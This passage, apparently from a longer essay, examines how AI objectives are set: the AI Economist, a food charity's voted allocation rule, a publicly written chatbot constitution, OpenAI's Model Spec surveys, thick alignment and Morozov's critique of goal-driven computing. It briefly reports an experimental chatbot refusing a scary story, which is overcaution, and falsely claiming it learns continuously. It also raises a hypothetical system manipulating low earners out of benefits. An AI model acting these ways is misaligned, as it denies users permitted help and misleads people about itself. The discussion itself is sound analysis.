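Human institutions can also neglect other values when they pursue a single goal. A finance ministry ordered only to minimise the Gini index would ignore freedom, just as the Bariloche model would have ignored most of what makes life pleasant if it had not included a minimum for "everything else". Adding goals or constraints can bring the neglected values back if people agree on what to add. Machines differ in that they apply their instructions more thoroughly. Mökander and Schroeder observe that officials' discretion and patchy enforcement have always softened the effect of laws, and that people might dislike their own laws if a computer applied them perfectly. But discretion also lets officials favour their friends, so removing it would have some benefit.

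The objection about obligation depends more on how a government uses the machine. Taxes are compulsory anyway, and Mökander and Schroeder cite research on Sweden and the United States suggesting that people obey laws more readily where the rules are clear and consistent. Most Swedes can file a tax return with a click on their phones, and such automation may well strengthen their sense of contributing to something shared. A tax schedule that changed continually and that nobody could explain would weaken it. Nobody can explain the AI Economist's schedules. But a parliament could use a computer to look for good tax schedules, reject any it couldn't justify to voters and leave the chosen one in place for years.

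Using a machine matters most for self-determination. In the AI Economist, the workers' preferences are fixed, so the tax-setter can change only their behaviour. The imagined system has no such restriction. Its objective would not rule out persuading low earners not to claim a benefit if that served its target better than paying them. Governments already try to change habits, for example by taxing tobacco, but they announce the tax and voters can vote them out. A system that runs thousands of small experiments would be much harder to notice or oppose. A government could avoid most of this danger by experimenting only in simulations, as Zheng and colleagues did, but it would then rely on simulated people who may not behave like real ones.

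Mökander and Schroeder concede one benefit of such models: somebody has to state the goal openly and precisely before a computer can pursue it. Citizens may not understand how the system works, but they can argue about whether they want equal incomes or equal opportunities, and what they would give up for either. A minister who promises fair taxes has committed to very little, but anyone with the AI Economist's formula can work out that it gives the richest person's gains no weight, though somebody still has to do the algebra and explain it to voters. Some voters may then withdraw their support, because people who agree on a tax often want it for different reasons, and a single formula would make them choose between those reasons.

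## Rules set by the people affected: a food charity and a chatbot

The researchers in Argentina and at Salesforce chose humane goals, but they wrote the formulas without asking the people they meant to help. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) shows how this can go wrong by imagining researchers who want a food bank's software to give the most food to the most people. With 100 meals and 20 visitors, the software could give one meal to each of the first 19 visitors and 81 to the last. This rule would feed everyone and waste nothing, so it would score the same as an equal split on the researchers' measure, even though the visitors could tell the difference.

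Two projects have let people outside the research team help write the rules a computer system follows. In 2019, the donors, volunteers, recipients and staff of a Pittsburgh food charity helped shape the software that decides where donations go. In 2023, about a thousand Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. In both projects, the participants' instructions were precise enough for a computer to use, but the organisers still decided whom to ask and what to ask them.

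### A model for each participant

412 Food Rescue takes food that shops and canteens can't use in time and passes it to shelters, food pantries and other nonprofits. A dispatcher picks a recipient for each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On busy days each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and tended to pick organisations that had come to mind recently. As a result, 20 percent of the recipients got 70 percent of the donations.

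The charity wanted software that would reduce this work and spread the food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how to weigh need against distance. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but it favours better-off neighbourhoods because that is where many donors are.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked 23 participants to choose which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. Three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors took part, and each answered 40 to 50 of these questions. The descriptions gave the travel time, the number of clients, the neighbourhood's income, poverty and access to fresh food, and how recently and how often the organisation had received donations. The researchers took these factors from interviews for an earlier study, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach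 to Algorithmic Services*, keeping those that people mentioned most and that had reliable data. The rule could not include anything that people valued but nobody had recorded, such as how kindly a pantry treats its clients.

From the answers, a program estimated how much each factor mattered to each person:

u = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a factor on a scale from 0 to 1, each β is the weight the person gives it, and u measures how strongly the person favours that recipient. People answer inconsistently, so the program treats each answer as reflecting u plus random error and calculates the weights that best fit the answers.

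Suppose a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty, −1 for travel time and 1 for the time since the last donation. A distant pantry in a poor district has values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 on these factors, so its u is 1.6 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.9. A nearby shelter in a richer district has values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so its u is 0.8. The volunteer's model therefore ranks the pantry first. If her weight for travel time were −2, the shelter would rank first, with a u of 0.6 compared with 0 for the pantry.

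Participants could also write a rule by hand, giving points for each factor. Of the 15 who did both and compared the results, ten preferred the model learned from their answers and five preferred their own rule. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his rule even though it predicted only 76 percent of his later choices, while the learned model predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A staff member decided the learned model was closer to what mattered in practice. She had put poverty and income first in her handwritten rule, but when she chose between two recipients, she thought about daily operations and put travel time first.

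Critics often object that voting treats values as fixed preferences that a survey only has to collect. The staff member's case supports this objection, since her values depended on how the researchers asked. But the exercise also let people work out what they thought. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't count. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their models.

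### Combining the models with a Borda vote

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the recipients. The software combines the rankings with a voting rule called the Borda count. If there are m recipients, the first in each ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last.

All but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Suppose everyone in a group agrees, and there are three possible recipients:

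| Group | Votes | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | After-school club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry | After-school club | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | After-school club | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | Pantry | After-school club |

The shelter gets 57 × 2 = 114 points, the pantry gets 43 × 2 + 57 × 1 = 143, and the club gets 43. The pantry wins because nobody puts it last, even though 57 of the 100 votes put the shelter first. The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable. Its result can also depend on which options are listed. Without the club, the shelter would beat the pantry by 57 to 43, so whoever decides which organisations are eligible can influence who wins.

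Lee and colleagues argue that participants could hardly cheat, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee. This makes it hard to rig any single donation, but a pantry in a well-off area could still gain on average by giving poverty little weight. Nobody seems to have done so, and every group's average model favoured poorer neighbourhoods.

The division of votes is more troubling. Each staff member had about 15 votes, and each person from a recipient organisation had three. Participants had a sensible reason for this, since the staff run the service and know it best. But when asked to share out power, they gave almost half of it to the staff, who already had it.

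The people who eat the food had no votes. The researchers explain that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them, and that the charity didn't have their contact details. Staff from shelters and pantries spoke for them. The participants were also nearly all white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey about their background had a university degree. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in a later version. Until they did, the rule wasn't quite set by the people affected, because it came from people who help the hungry.

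### Effects on need, distance and equality

The team tested the rule on 1,760 donations the charity received over five months in 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Collective rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
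| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = equal, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |

Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the rule came fairly close to an equal distribution while also favouring poorer areas, and it did not lengthen drives. The charity had expected that serving needier areas would mean driving further, but its dispatchers, working from memory, had been doing poorly on both need and distance. This was an easy case, like the hospital's switch from cost to illness, because neither test reached the point where helping one group requires a real sacrifice from another.

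The comparison also can't show that voting caused the improvement. A programmer who gave sensible weights to poverty and distance might have done as well without asking anyone. The simulation included only some of the constraints dispatchers face, such as opening hours and the kinds of food each recipient accepts. Lee and colleagues planned to try the rule in daily use next.

Participation had clearer effects on the participants, who said it made them trust the rule and the charity more, although they had volunteered for the study and probably liked the charity already. One staff member had assumed that volunteers hated long drives, but found that many gave travel time no special weight. She realised she had mostly heard from those who complained. One volunteer trusted the charity less afterwards, because she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered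 most to her. That is arguably a success too, since she could now dispute a priority that nobody had written down before.

The software showed a dispatcher at the charity the twelve highest-scoring recipients and how each group had ranked them, and the dispatcher made the final choice. Nearly all the participants wanted it this way. One staff member explained that a computer would never know that someone at a particular place loves peaches and makes peach pies. This discretion would also let a dispatcher go back to favouring familiar organisations, but she would now see the other groups' rankings when she did so.

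### Principles for a chatbot

The charity's participants had to weigh about eight factors. No such list exists for a chatbot, which may have to discuss subjects as different as divorce, chemistry and the moon landing. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses written principles instead. A language model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, such as honesty, and its judgments replace many of the human ratings in training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the choices of hired raters.

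Anthropic normally writes the list of principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to write one. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants added another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.

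The organisers' moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that training could not carry out. One such proposal was that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot can't do if it can only write replies. Excluding these proposals was reasonable, but it limited the exercise to the manner and values of the chatbot's replies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the process did not cover how the company is run, and that it could distract people from such questions.

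To choose among the remaining statements, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The score for a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About three-quarters of all voters support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution had a score of 0.723, which would take about 85 percent agreement in each group if both agreed equally. The team set this threshold by accepting statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought a list of similar length would be more likely to work in training.

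*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process amounts to majority rule, but with a threshold this high, the stronger objection seems to be that a minority could block a statement. A statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights failed, and so did one that put personal responsibility before collective welfare. The principles that passed were mostly ones hardly anyone would oppose, such as honesty and respect. Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a hopeful sign that public input could cross party lines. They also concede that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it, and that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

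Finally, the team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Merging matters because repeating an idea gives it more weight in training. Anthropic's list uses the word "harmless" six times, while the public list contains each idea roughly once. The public's ideas therefore get roughly equal weight, although nobody had voted for that.

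### How the public's chatbot differed

The final constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's, which draws on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Its principles tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's mostly describe behaviour to avoid. Only Anthropic's list includes a rule against posing as a doctor or lawyer.

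Anthropic's constitution also has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The public constitution has no such principle, although the organisers included a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives among their 21 examples. Everyone who voted lived in the United States, so people elsewhere who would use the chatbot were not represented. A company's experts may sometimes protect outsiders better than a vote that excludes them. The sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't match it by race. The team also included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trial runs without this filter had produced a lot of junk.

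The team trained two chatbots that differed only in their constitutions. The public and standard versions scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. On harm, the standard version scored 22 points higher on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, a gap that corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, but the gap is small either way.

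The public version showed less social bias than the standard version in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a chatbot falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The drop was especially large for disability, which the public constitution mentions and the standard one doesn't. Another reason for the lower bias may be that a chatbot trained to be impartial is more likely to say it can't tell, which is the right answer in this test. Impartiality also made the public version decline to give political opinions more often, so it resembled every political group slightly less than the standard version did on a test that compares a chatbot's opinions with those of Americans. Participants apparently wanted a chatbot that stayed out of politics rather than one that agreed with them.

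The principles affected individual answers, sometimes in ways that the voters are unlikely to have wanted. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public version explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard version declined to take a view. But the public constitution also favours the response that is "least scary", and the public version refused when someone asked for a very scary story. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public version replied that it was continuously learning, while the standard version correctly explained that conversations did not change what it knew.

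Such examples are suggestive, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either chatbot followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet tested this for individual principles. The public version was an experiment, not a product. However, according to the documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights from this research. It was only one of 75 principles, but it reached far more people than the experiment did.

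### OpenAI's surveys and its veto

OpenAI's public exercise was closer to its products from the start because it concerned the Model Spec, the document describing how the company's models should behave. OpenAI first ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it mentions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. It then recruited about 1,000 participants from 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025). A third of these participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

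These participants each read between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their rankings, but didn't write principles. This avoids one weakness of Anthropic's exercise, which is that people who all favour "respect" may still choose different answers. Its own weakness is that somebody has to infer a general rule from the rankings. OpenAI used both researchers and a language model for this, and did not check with the participants that the proposed rules were what they had meant.

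To find out where the public disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement over pairs of answers, as seems likely, guessing would have scored 50 percent. The figure may overstate public agreement with the Spec because, as OpenAI points out, the model had already learned from data about human preferences. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

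OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposed changes, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on principle or as impractical. Changes to the most basic rules were the least likely to pass. The company had a fair argument for keeping this veto. A person judging one answer at a time may see no harm in a chatbot writing a political message for a particular kind of voter, but a company has to consider what happens when somebody requests a million such messages. As with social media feeds, people's preferences about their own conversations leave out the effects on others.

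A citizens' council with a veto could also consider those effects, and it would not have OpenAI's interest in the outcome. *WeBuildAI* distinguishes direct participation, in which people's choices go straight into the algorithm, from mediated participation, in which they inform designers who remain in control. OpenAI's survey is mediated participation. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company writes that such mechanisms "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". This overstates the public's control, since the company may reject the survey's results. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of consultations that lead to no visible change. OpenAI did at least publish the data and explain some of its rejections, so outsiders can check how it used the answers.

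OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the models within them. Users therefore have no vote on the boundaries that apply to their conversations.

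### Thick alignment

Some critics would still object if the samples were larger and the veto weaker. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) uses ideas from anthropology to argue that most proposals for aligning AI with human values, including many participatory ones, share three assumptions they ought to question: that developers can infer values from behaviour and express them as numbers, that those numbers capture what matters, and that a value makes a good target for optimisation once it is defined precisely enough. Schmer-Galunder calls alignment that depends on these assumptions "thin".

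The word "thick" comes from a distinction that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle illustrated with a wink. A thin description records only that an eyelid moved, while a thick one explains whether the movement was a twitch, a signal or a parody of a signal. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the idea to study cockfights in Bali, where men bet large sums at even odds on birds that were plainly going to lose. The men were showing loyalty to their allies and saving face, but software that learned from their bets would rate them as bad judges of birds. Thick alignment, a term that Schmer-Galunder takes from Alondra Nelson, would begin by finding out what people's actions mean to them.

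By this standard, the food charity's models are thin because they leave out people's reasons for their choices. A volunteer may choose the nearer shelter because petrol is expensive, because the food will arrive fresher or because she knows the cook, but in each case the model only increases the weight on travel time. The researchers heard many of these reasons when they asked participants to think aloud as they chose, but the formula could not include them.

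Schmer-Galunder also objects that optimisation treats more as better, while many values have a right amount. Courage, for example, is a fitting response to danger, and somebody who takes as many risks as possible is reckless. The public constitution is open to this criticism because nearly every principle favours the response that is "most" or "least" something, and the refused ghost story is the kind of result one would expect. Training on 75 principles reduces the problem, since favouring the least scary answer competes with favouring the most creative and the most helpful, but nobody chose the resulting balance.

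The argument is less convincing about where optimisation is harmless. Schmer-Galunder accepts it for logistics and resource allocation, and includes better health outcomes among the goals where "better" is unambiguous. Dividing donated food among shelters is a logistics problem, yet the participants disagreed about what a better division was. The Bariloche model was optimised for a health outcome, yet its results could show long lives during a famine. Habermas made a similar distinction between technical and human matters, and Feenberg's criticism of that distinction also applies here.

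### What a developer would do differently

Schmer-Galunder calls the paper "not a roadmap but a reorientation". It recommends giving affected communities the authority to interpret their own values, protecting what resists optimisation, and making developers accountable to later generations. These aims are general, but following them would have changed some decisions in the cases above.

A developer who accepted them would spend time with the people affected before deciding what to ask. At the food charity, the developer would start with the clients, who may know nothing about dispatching but know whether they have a stove to cook the food on and whether queuing for it in public embarrasses them. Anthropologists often stay with a community for one to three years, which Schmer-Galunder admits is impractical here, but a few weeks in a dozen food pantries would be feasible. Nobody could do the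 same for every community that uses a chatbot, so a developer would probably have to let different groups set different defaults, an idea that OpenAI also mentions.

The developer would also let people refuse. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Birhane and others, points out that declining to take part can be a form of participation. Neither the charity's participants nor Anthropic's had a vote on whether to build the system. The researchers also had no way to count people who stayed away because they disliked the idea.

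Some things would stay out of the objective. Schmer-Galunder argues that a friendship pursued for its usefulness is no longer a friendship. A company that makes a companion chatbot could therefore adopt a constraint, rather than another weighted term, that the chatbot is never rewarded for making users more attached, however well attachment predicts sales.

Finally, the developer would expect people's answers to change. Lee and colleagues hoped to run an open system in which people could join at any time and revise their models. This would suit thick alignment better than a single vote. Morozov similarly claims that people's values form partly through using a technology, so any vote held before its release would be premature.

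Letting communities do the interpreting doesn't settle who speaks for them. Women could not take part in the Balinese cockfights, and the men who did were often the most respected in the village. A developer who asked those men what the community valued would get an answer rich in context that left out half the village. Counting votes would include the women, though it is a crude way to deal with the problem.

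A chatbot also has to give some answer when a user writes that her father has died. If its developer declines to define a good reply, the chatbot will still answer in ways it learned from internet text and the habits of paid raters. Thick alignment gives the developer reasons to consult bereaved people first and to distrust any score for how well the chatbot consoles them. The developer must still decide which replies to train it to give.

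## Morozov's case for computing without fixed goals

In *The AI We Deserve*, an essay that Boston Review (2024) published with eight replies, Evgeny Morozov argues that computers should help people discover what they want, not just reach goals they already have. His doubt about voting on a technology before its release is part of this larger argument.

Morozov disagrees with two camps. "Realists" accept today's AI and want to make it more transparent, more open or publicly owned. "Refuseniks" think its military origins have permanently spoiled it. He thinks both camps assume that no other kind of AI could have been developed, so he asks what computer scientists might have built without the Cold War.

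### The General Problem Solver and the office

Morozov's history starts with the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw first ran in 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the program, which used a method called means-ends analysis. It compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it couldn't yet apply that operation, it set a new goal of making the operation applicable.

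*General Problem Solver*, a summary for teachers, reproduces part of the program's work on a logic problem. The program had to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It swapped the two halves, rewrote "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q", and then swapped P and Q. It also rejected a subgoal that was no easier than the one it already had. It stopped when the two expressions matched, without evaluating whether the result was worth proving.

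Morozov sees the same fixation on goals in the neural networks that later displaced such programs. He thinks the early tools resembled the reasoning of clerks and administrators because the corporations, government agencies and armed forces that employed such people funded the research. He calls these organisations the "Efficiency Lobby". Simon had tried to build a science of public administration before turning to AI.

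The computer scientist Terry Winograd made a related comparison in 1987, saying that AI techniques are to the mind "what bureaucracy is to human social interaction". A benefits office reduces a family's troubles to entries on a form and applies rules to the entries. The AI of the time did much the same when it tried to capture doctors' and lawyers' judgement as rules. In *Thinking machines*, Winograd attributes the field's difficulties to its rationalist philosophy, not to silicon chips or logic.

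### Whether demand for efficiency shaped AI

The record supports part of this history. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Air Force and Navy paid for most of the work on the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon were based at a business school in Pittsburgh that pioneered quantitative research on management, which may help explain why they studied thinking as a kind of decision-making.

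Other parts of Morozov's account fit the historical record less well. The Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which historians usually treat as the start of the field, received $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation and staff from industry, but no government money. IBM should have been a leading member of any Efficiency Lobby, but its interest soon declined, and an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

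The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), began paying for AI on a large scale in 1962 and asked for little in return. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Pressure for useful results came mainly after 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the military to fund basic research only if it had a "direct and apparent" military use. In 1983 the agency announced a ten-year, $1 billion programme to produce a pilot's assistant, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing air battles. By then AI researchers had been writing goal-seeking programs for more than 25 years, so this pressure can't explain why they started.

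Agre (1997), who took a doctorate in AI before becoming a social scientist, has a better explanation. Morozov cites his remark about the military's indulgence as an example of researchers claiming independence. But Agre thinks AI's founders and their funders already saw the world as one large technical system to be run by rational analysis, so officials could safely leave the laboratories alone. In his view, the founders didn't tailor their work to the military, but they didn't think independently of it either. Agre's own graduate fellowship came from a foundation that supported military research, and he used some of his paid time to read philosophy and literary theory. His account helps Morozov explain why so few radical alternatives emerged, and it suggests that the reason was a shared habit of thought more than a lobby.

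Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, draws a different lesson from the same events. In *The Real Legacy of Cybernetics*, Tang points out that J. C. R. Licklider's office at ARPA also funded the network that grew into the internet and Douglas Engelbart's research on using computers to extend human abilities. In Tang's account, the agency turned to a narrow idea of efficiency because opponents of the Vietnam War restricted what it could fund. The dates in the National Research Council's history fit this account, although the council adds that the main AI laboratories lost little money. Its history relies heavily on published accounts and interviews with heads of AI centres, and Garvey (2018) warns in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that insiders have written most histories of the field.

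Commercial demand has probably influenced today's AI more than the military has. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, argue that the military shaped modern AI even less than it shaped the modern internet, because AI worked so badly for so long. That may go a little too far, since Alspector and Dietterich, in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, count neural networks among the research the agency supported and guided. But the current preference for very large models suits the few firms that can afford them. Morozov therefore has good evidence that institutions decided which kinds of AI grew. He has less evidence that they made researchers equate intelligence with problem solving. Researchers had a simpler reason to do so, since anyone can check whether a program has reached a stated goal.

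### A stone that suggests a spear

Morozov takes his alternative from Hans Otto Storm, an American radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. In *Eolithism and Design*, Storm contrasts two ways of making things. A designer knows roughly what she wants, chooses uniform materials and works out the whole structure in her head before building it. The other way is named after eoliths, stones that prehistoric people were thought to have picked up and used with little shaping. A well-fed man with nothing on his mind crosses a field of stones and notices one that might do for a spearhead. He decides to make a spear only after noticing the stone. If the shaping goes wrong, he can turn the stone into something else.

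Storm's walker may notice a use for the stone in his hand that nobody has thought of. A solver can't, because it chooses from a list of uses that somebody had to write. An economist might reply that the walker is still optimising, with an objective function that covers everything useful he could make. But a solver can match him only when the uses are already listed. Suppose the stone is worth 8 as a spearhead and 5 as a scraper, and a crack lowers these values to 1 and 4. A solver with both uses on its list will switch to the scraper, just as he would.

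Morozov calls this way of thinking "ecological reason". It depends on a person's surroundings and on what they are doing with their life, so two people may see different things in the same stone. He believes a machine can't have it, and compares trying to give it to one to giving a computer a Rorschach inkblot test, where the answers mean little unless they come from someone who has lived a life. His proposal doesn't depend on that claim, because he wants machines to help people reason this way. A program that suggests forty uses for a stone could be helpful even if none of them meant anything to the program.

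Storm admitted that a designed article, where one is available, usually fits the need better than an improvised one and looks more elegant. Improvisation works best with irregular materials, as when a sawyer decides how to cut each log. But Storm also noticed that mass production makes customers improvise, because factories standardise whatever they can make in volume. A man who needs a twenty-gallon tank has to choose between ten gallons and thirty. Carers who use AI designed around highly paid office work may be in the same position.

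### Whether a language model has a goal

Morozov thinks language models suit this way of working better than earlier AI did, because they are general and lack a built-in goal. Kasy's definition of AI as the maximisation of a measurable objective describes how developers train a model to predict text, please raters and pass tests. Those objectives don't determine what people will use the finished model for, so the two descriptions don't conflict.

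Morozov's own example is a language-learning program he made in less than an afternoon, although he can't write code. While using one AI service, he noticed a feature and wondered whether he could link the service to two others. ChatGPT wrote the code, and the program produced sixty stories in six languages, with audio, in fifteen minutes. He compares ChatGPT to a workshop where Storm's walker could find out what his stone is good for.

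But the training objective still affects what happens in the workshop. In *AI's Walking Dog*, the musician Brian Eno, who has tried several AI songwriting tools, complains that a system built to take the most probable next step tends toward cliché, so he has to tell it not to rhyme "moon" with "June". Training on tasks that a computer can check probably pushes models further toward finishing whatever they are given, and gives them little practice at noticing that a task isn't worth doing. As such training grows, the finished models move closer to Kasy's description and further from Morozov's.

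The seller also has an objective, and a company paid by the query has little reason to help learners share answers it has already produced. One of the services Morozov used costs $99 a month, and OpenAI charges his program even for the answer that London is the capital of the United Kingdom. Morozov compares this to fencing off the field of stones and charging admission, which is close to Kasy's point about who owns the inputs.

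### Project Cybersyn

Morozov looks to South America in the early 1970s for another way of organising computing. Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising much of Chile's industry and needed to coordinate it. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design a system for doing so. The historian Eden Medina recounts the history of the system, Project Cybersyn, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

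Chile had few computers, so the team built the system around telex machines, which exchange typed messages over a wire. Hundreds were lying unused in the country. Factories were to send figures such as output and absenteeism to Santiago, where staff fed them into a mainframe computer.

Beer wanted to compare what each plant was doing with what it could do. Suppose a cement works produces 80 tonnes a day, could produce 100 with its present equipment, and could produce 125 if somebody removed a bottleneck. Beer's three ratios are

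productivity = 80 / 100 = 0.8

latency = 100 / 125 = 0.8

performance = 80 / 125 = 0.64

A program called Cyberstride compared new figures with earlier ones and estimated whether a change was a blip, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. It sent alerts to the factory first, and to the level above only if the factory didn't solve the problem within an agreed time. Beer meant this rule to protect the factories' independence, although the network also let officials in Santiago watch them.

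The operations room, the best-known part of the project, had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests, facing screens on the walls. Designers drew many of the charts by hand. The government never used the prototype for routine decisions.

The telex network proved more useful. In October 1972 truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike and cut off deliveries across the country. Officials used the network to find out where the shortages were and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks still running. Medina reports that it carried about 2,000 messages a day. The strike ended in November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet, so the network helped the government survive but didn't settle the dispute. This is closer to Storm's stone than anything in Beer's plans, because officials had picked up idle machines for one purpose and then found another. Yet they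 used them with a definite goal, to keep the country supplied.

Morozov writes that workers in managerial roles would use Cybersyn's operations room to make informed decisions. Beer hoped for something similar, but Medina found that it hardly happened. The engineers who modelled the factories were supposed to consult workers but dealt mostly with managers. In *The AI We Deserve?*, a report on a Stanford discussion with Morozov, Tang and Winograd, Ruth worries that Morozov may romanticise such projects without explaining why they failed. The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn, but it doesn't explain why workers had so little part in the project before then.

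Morozov grants that Cybersyn was meant to promote instrumental reason. Beer's ratios measure how far a cement plant falls short of its potential, but they don't help decide whether Chile needs more cement. Morozov values the project because it was supposed to combine routine administration with discussion of alternatives.

### Varsavsky's numerical experiments

The Argentine scientist Oscar Varsavsky started from alternative "styles" of development and used computers to work out what each would require and cost, a method he called numerical experimentation. Morozov lists five of these styles: hippie, authoritarian, company-centric, creative and people-centric. Varsavsky preferred the last two, but the computer was meant to show citizens the consequences of each style so that they could choose.

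In a hypothetical community of 100 workers, each hour of work produces either one unit of goods or one hour of care.

| Style | Working week | Goods per week | Hours of care per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| More goods | 40 hours | 3,600 | 400 |
| More care | 40 hours | 2,800 | 1,200 |
| More free time | 32 hours | 2,400 | 800 |

To choose the best style, an optimiser would need to know how many goods an hour of care or leisure is worth. An experimenter instead simulates how each style would play out over time. The second style might leave too few goods to replace worn-out machinery, so that output begins to fall after six years. People might then ask for a fourth style that nobody had listed, such as more care and a slightly longer week until they have replaced the machines. They would be revising their ends by working with the means, as Storm's walker does.

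This adds to the methods in the earlier cases, because the computer can help without everyone first agreeing on one formula. But the modeller still has a lot of power. If the equations leave out exhaustion, a sixty-hour week will look better than it is. Naming a style "authoritarian" also discourages people from voting for it. Morozov mentions the Bariloche model as part of the same movement, though it fits his argument less well because it maximised a fixed goal, life expectancy.

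Morozov finds a modern equivalent in participatory budgeting, where residents use statistical software to compare ways of spending public money. Most such schemes are local. They help residents choose among the options and can also let people dispute what the problem is.

### Care, trust and power

Winograd's main objection in the forum is that Morozov contrasts efficiency with play and leaves out care. In *Machines of Caring Grace*, Winograd recalls the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn". A clerk who says she understands but the rules are the rules keeps her concern for the person out of the decision, and a playful machine would be no better. In the talk *What's up with AI*, Winograd (2025) listed displaced relationships and abandoned responsibility among his concerns.

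The two also disagree about the Coordinator, an office program that Winograd designed with Flores in the 1980s. Its users labeled their messages as requests, promises and so on, so that colleagues knew what they had agreed to. Morozov thinks it still served defined goals and mentions critics who said it strengthened managers' control. Winograd replies that it was meant to make people take their commitments to one another seriously. Both could be right, since an employer can use a record of promises to discipline the people who made them.

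Schneier and Sanders defend solving problems and pursuing goals, and point out that Morozov's own program has the explicit goal of learning languages. They worry more about trust, because a few companies decide in secret how to train the leading models. They want governments and civil society to build open models as public infrastructure. Winograd is less hopeful about public control, given today's governments.

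Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, doubt that opening up the process will achieve much. In *AI's Missing Others*, they argue that inviting nurses or tenants to take part is often an empty gesture while a few firms hold the power, and that many plans for public AI would make only minor changes to what industry is doing. OpenAI's veto over its own public survey gives some support to this view. They also think Morozov puts too much faith in technology's power to liberate people.

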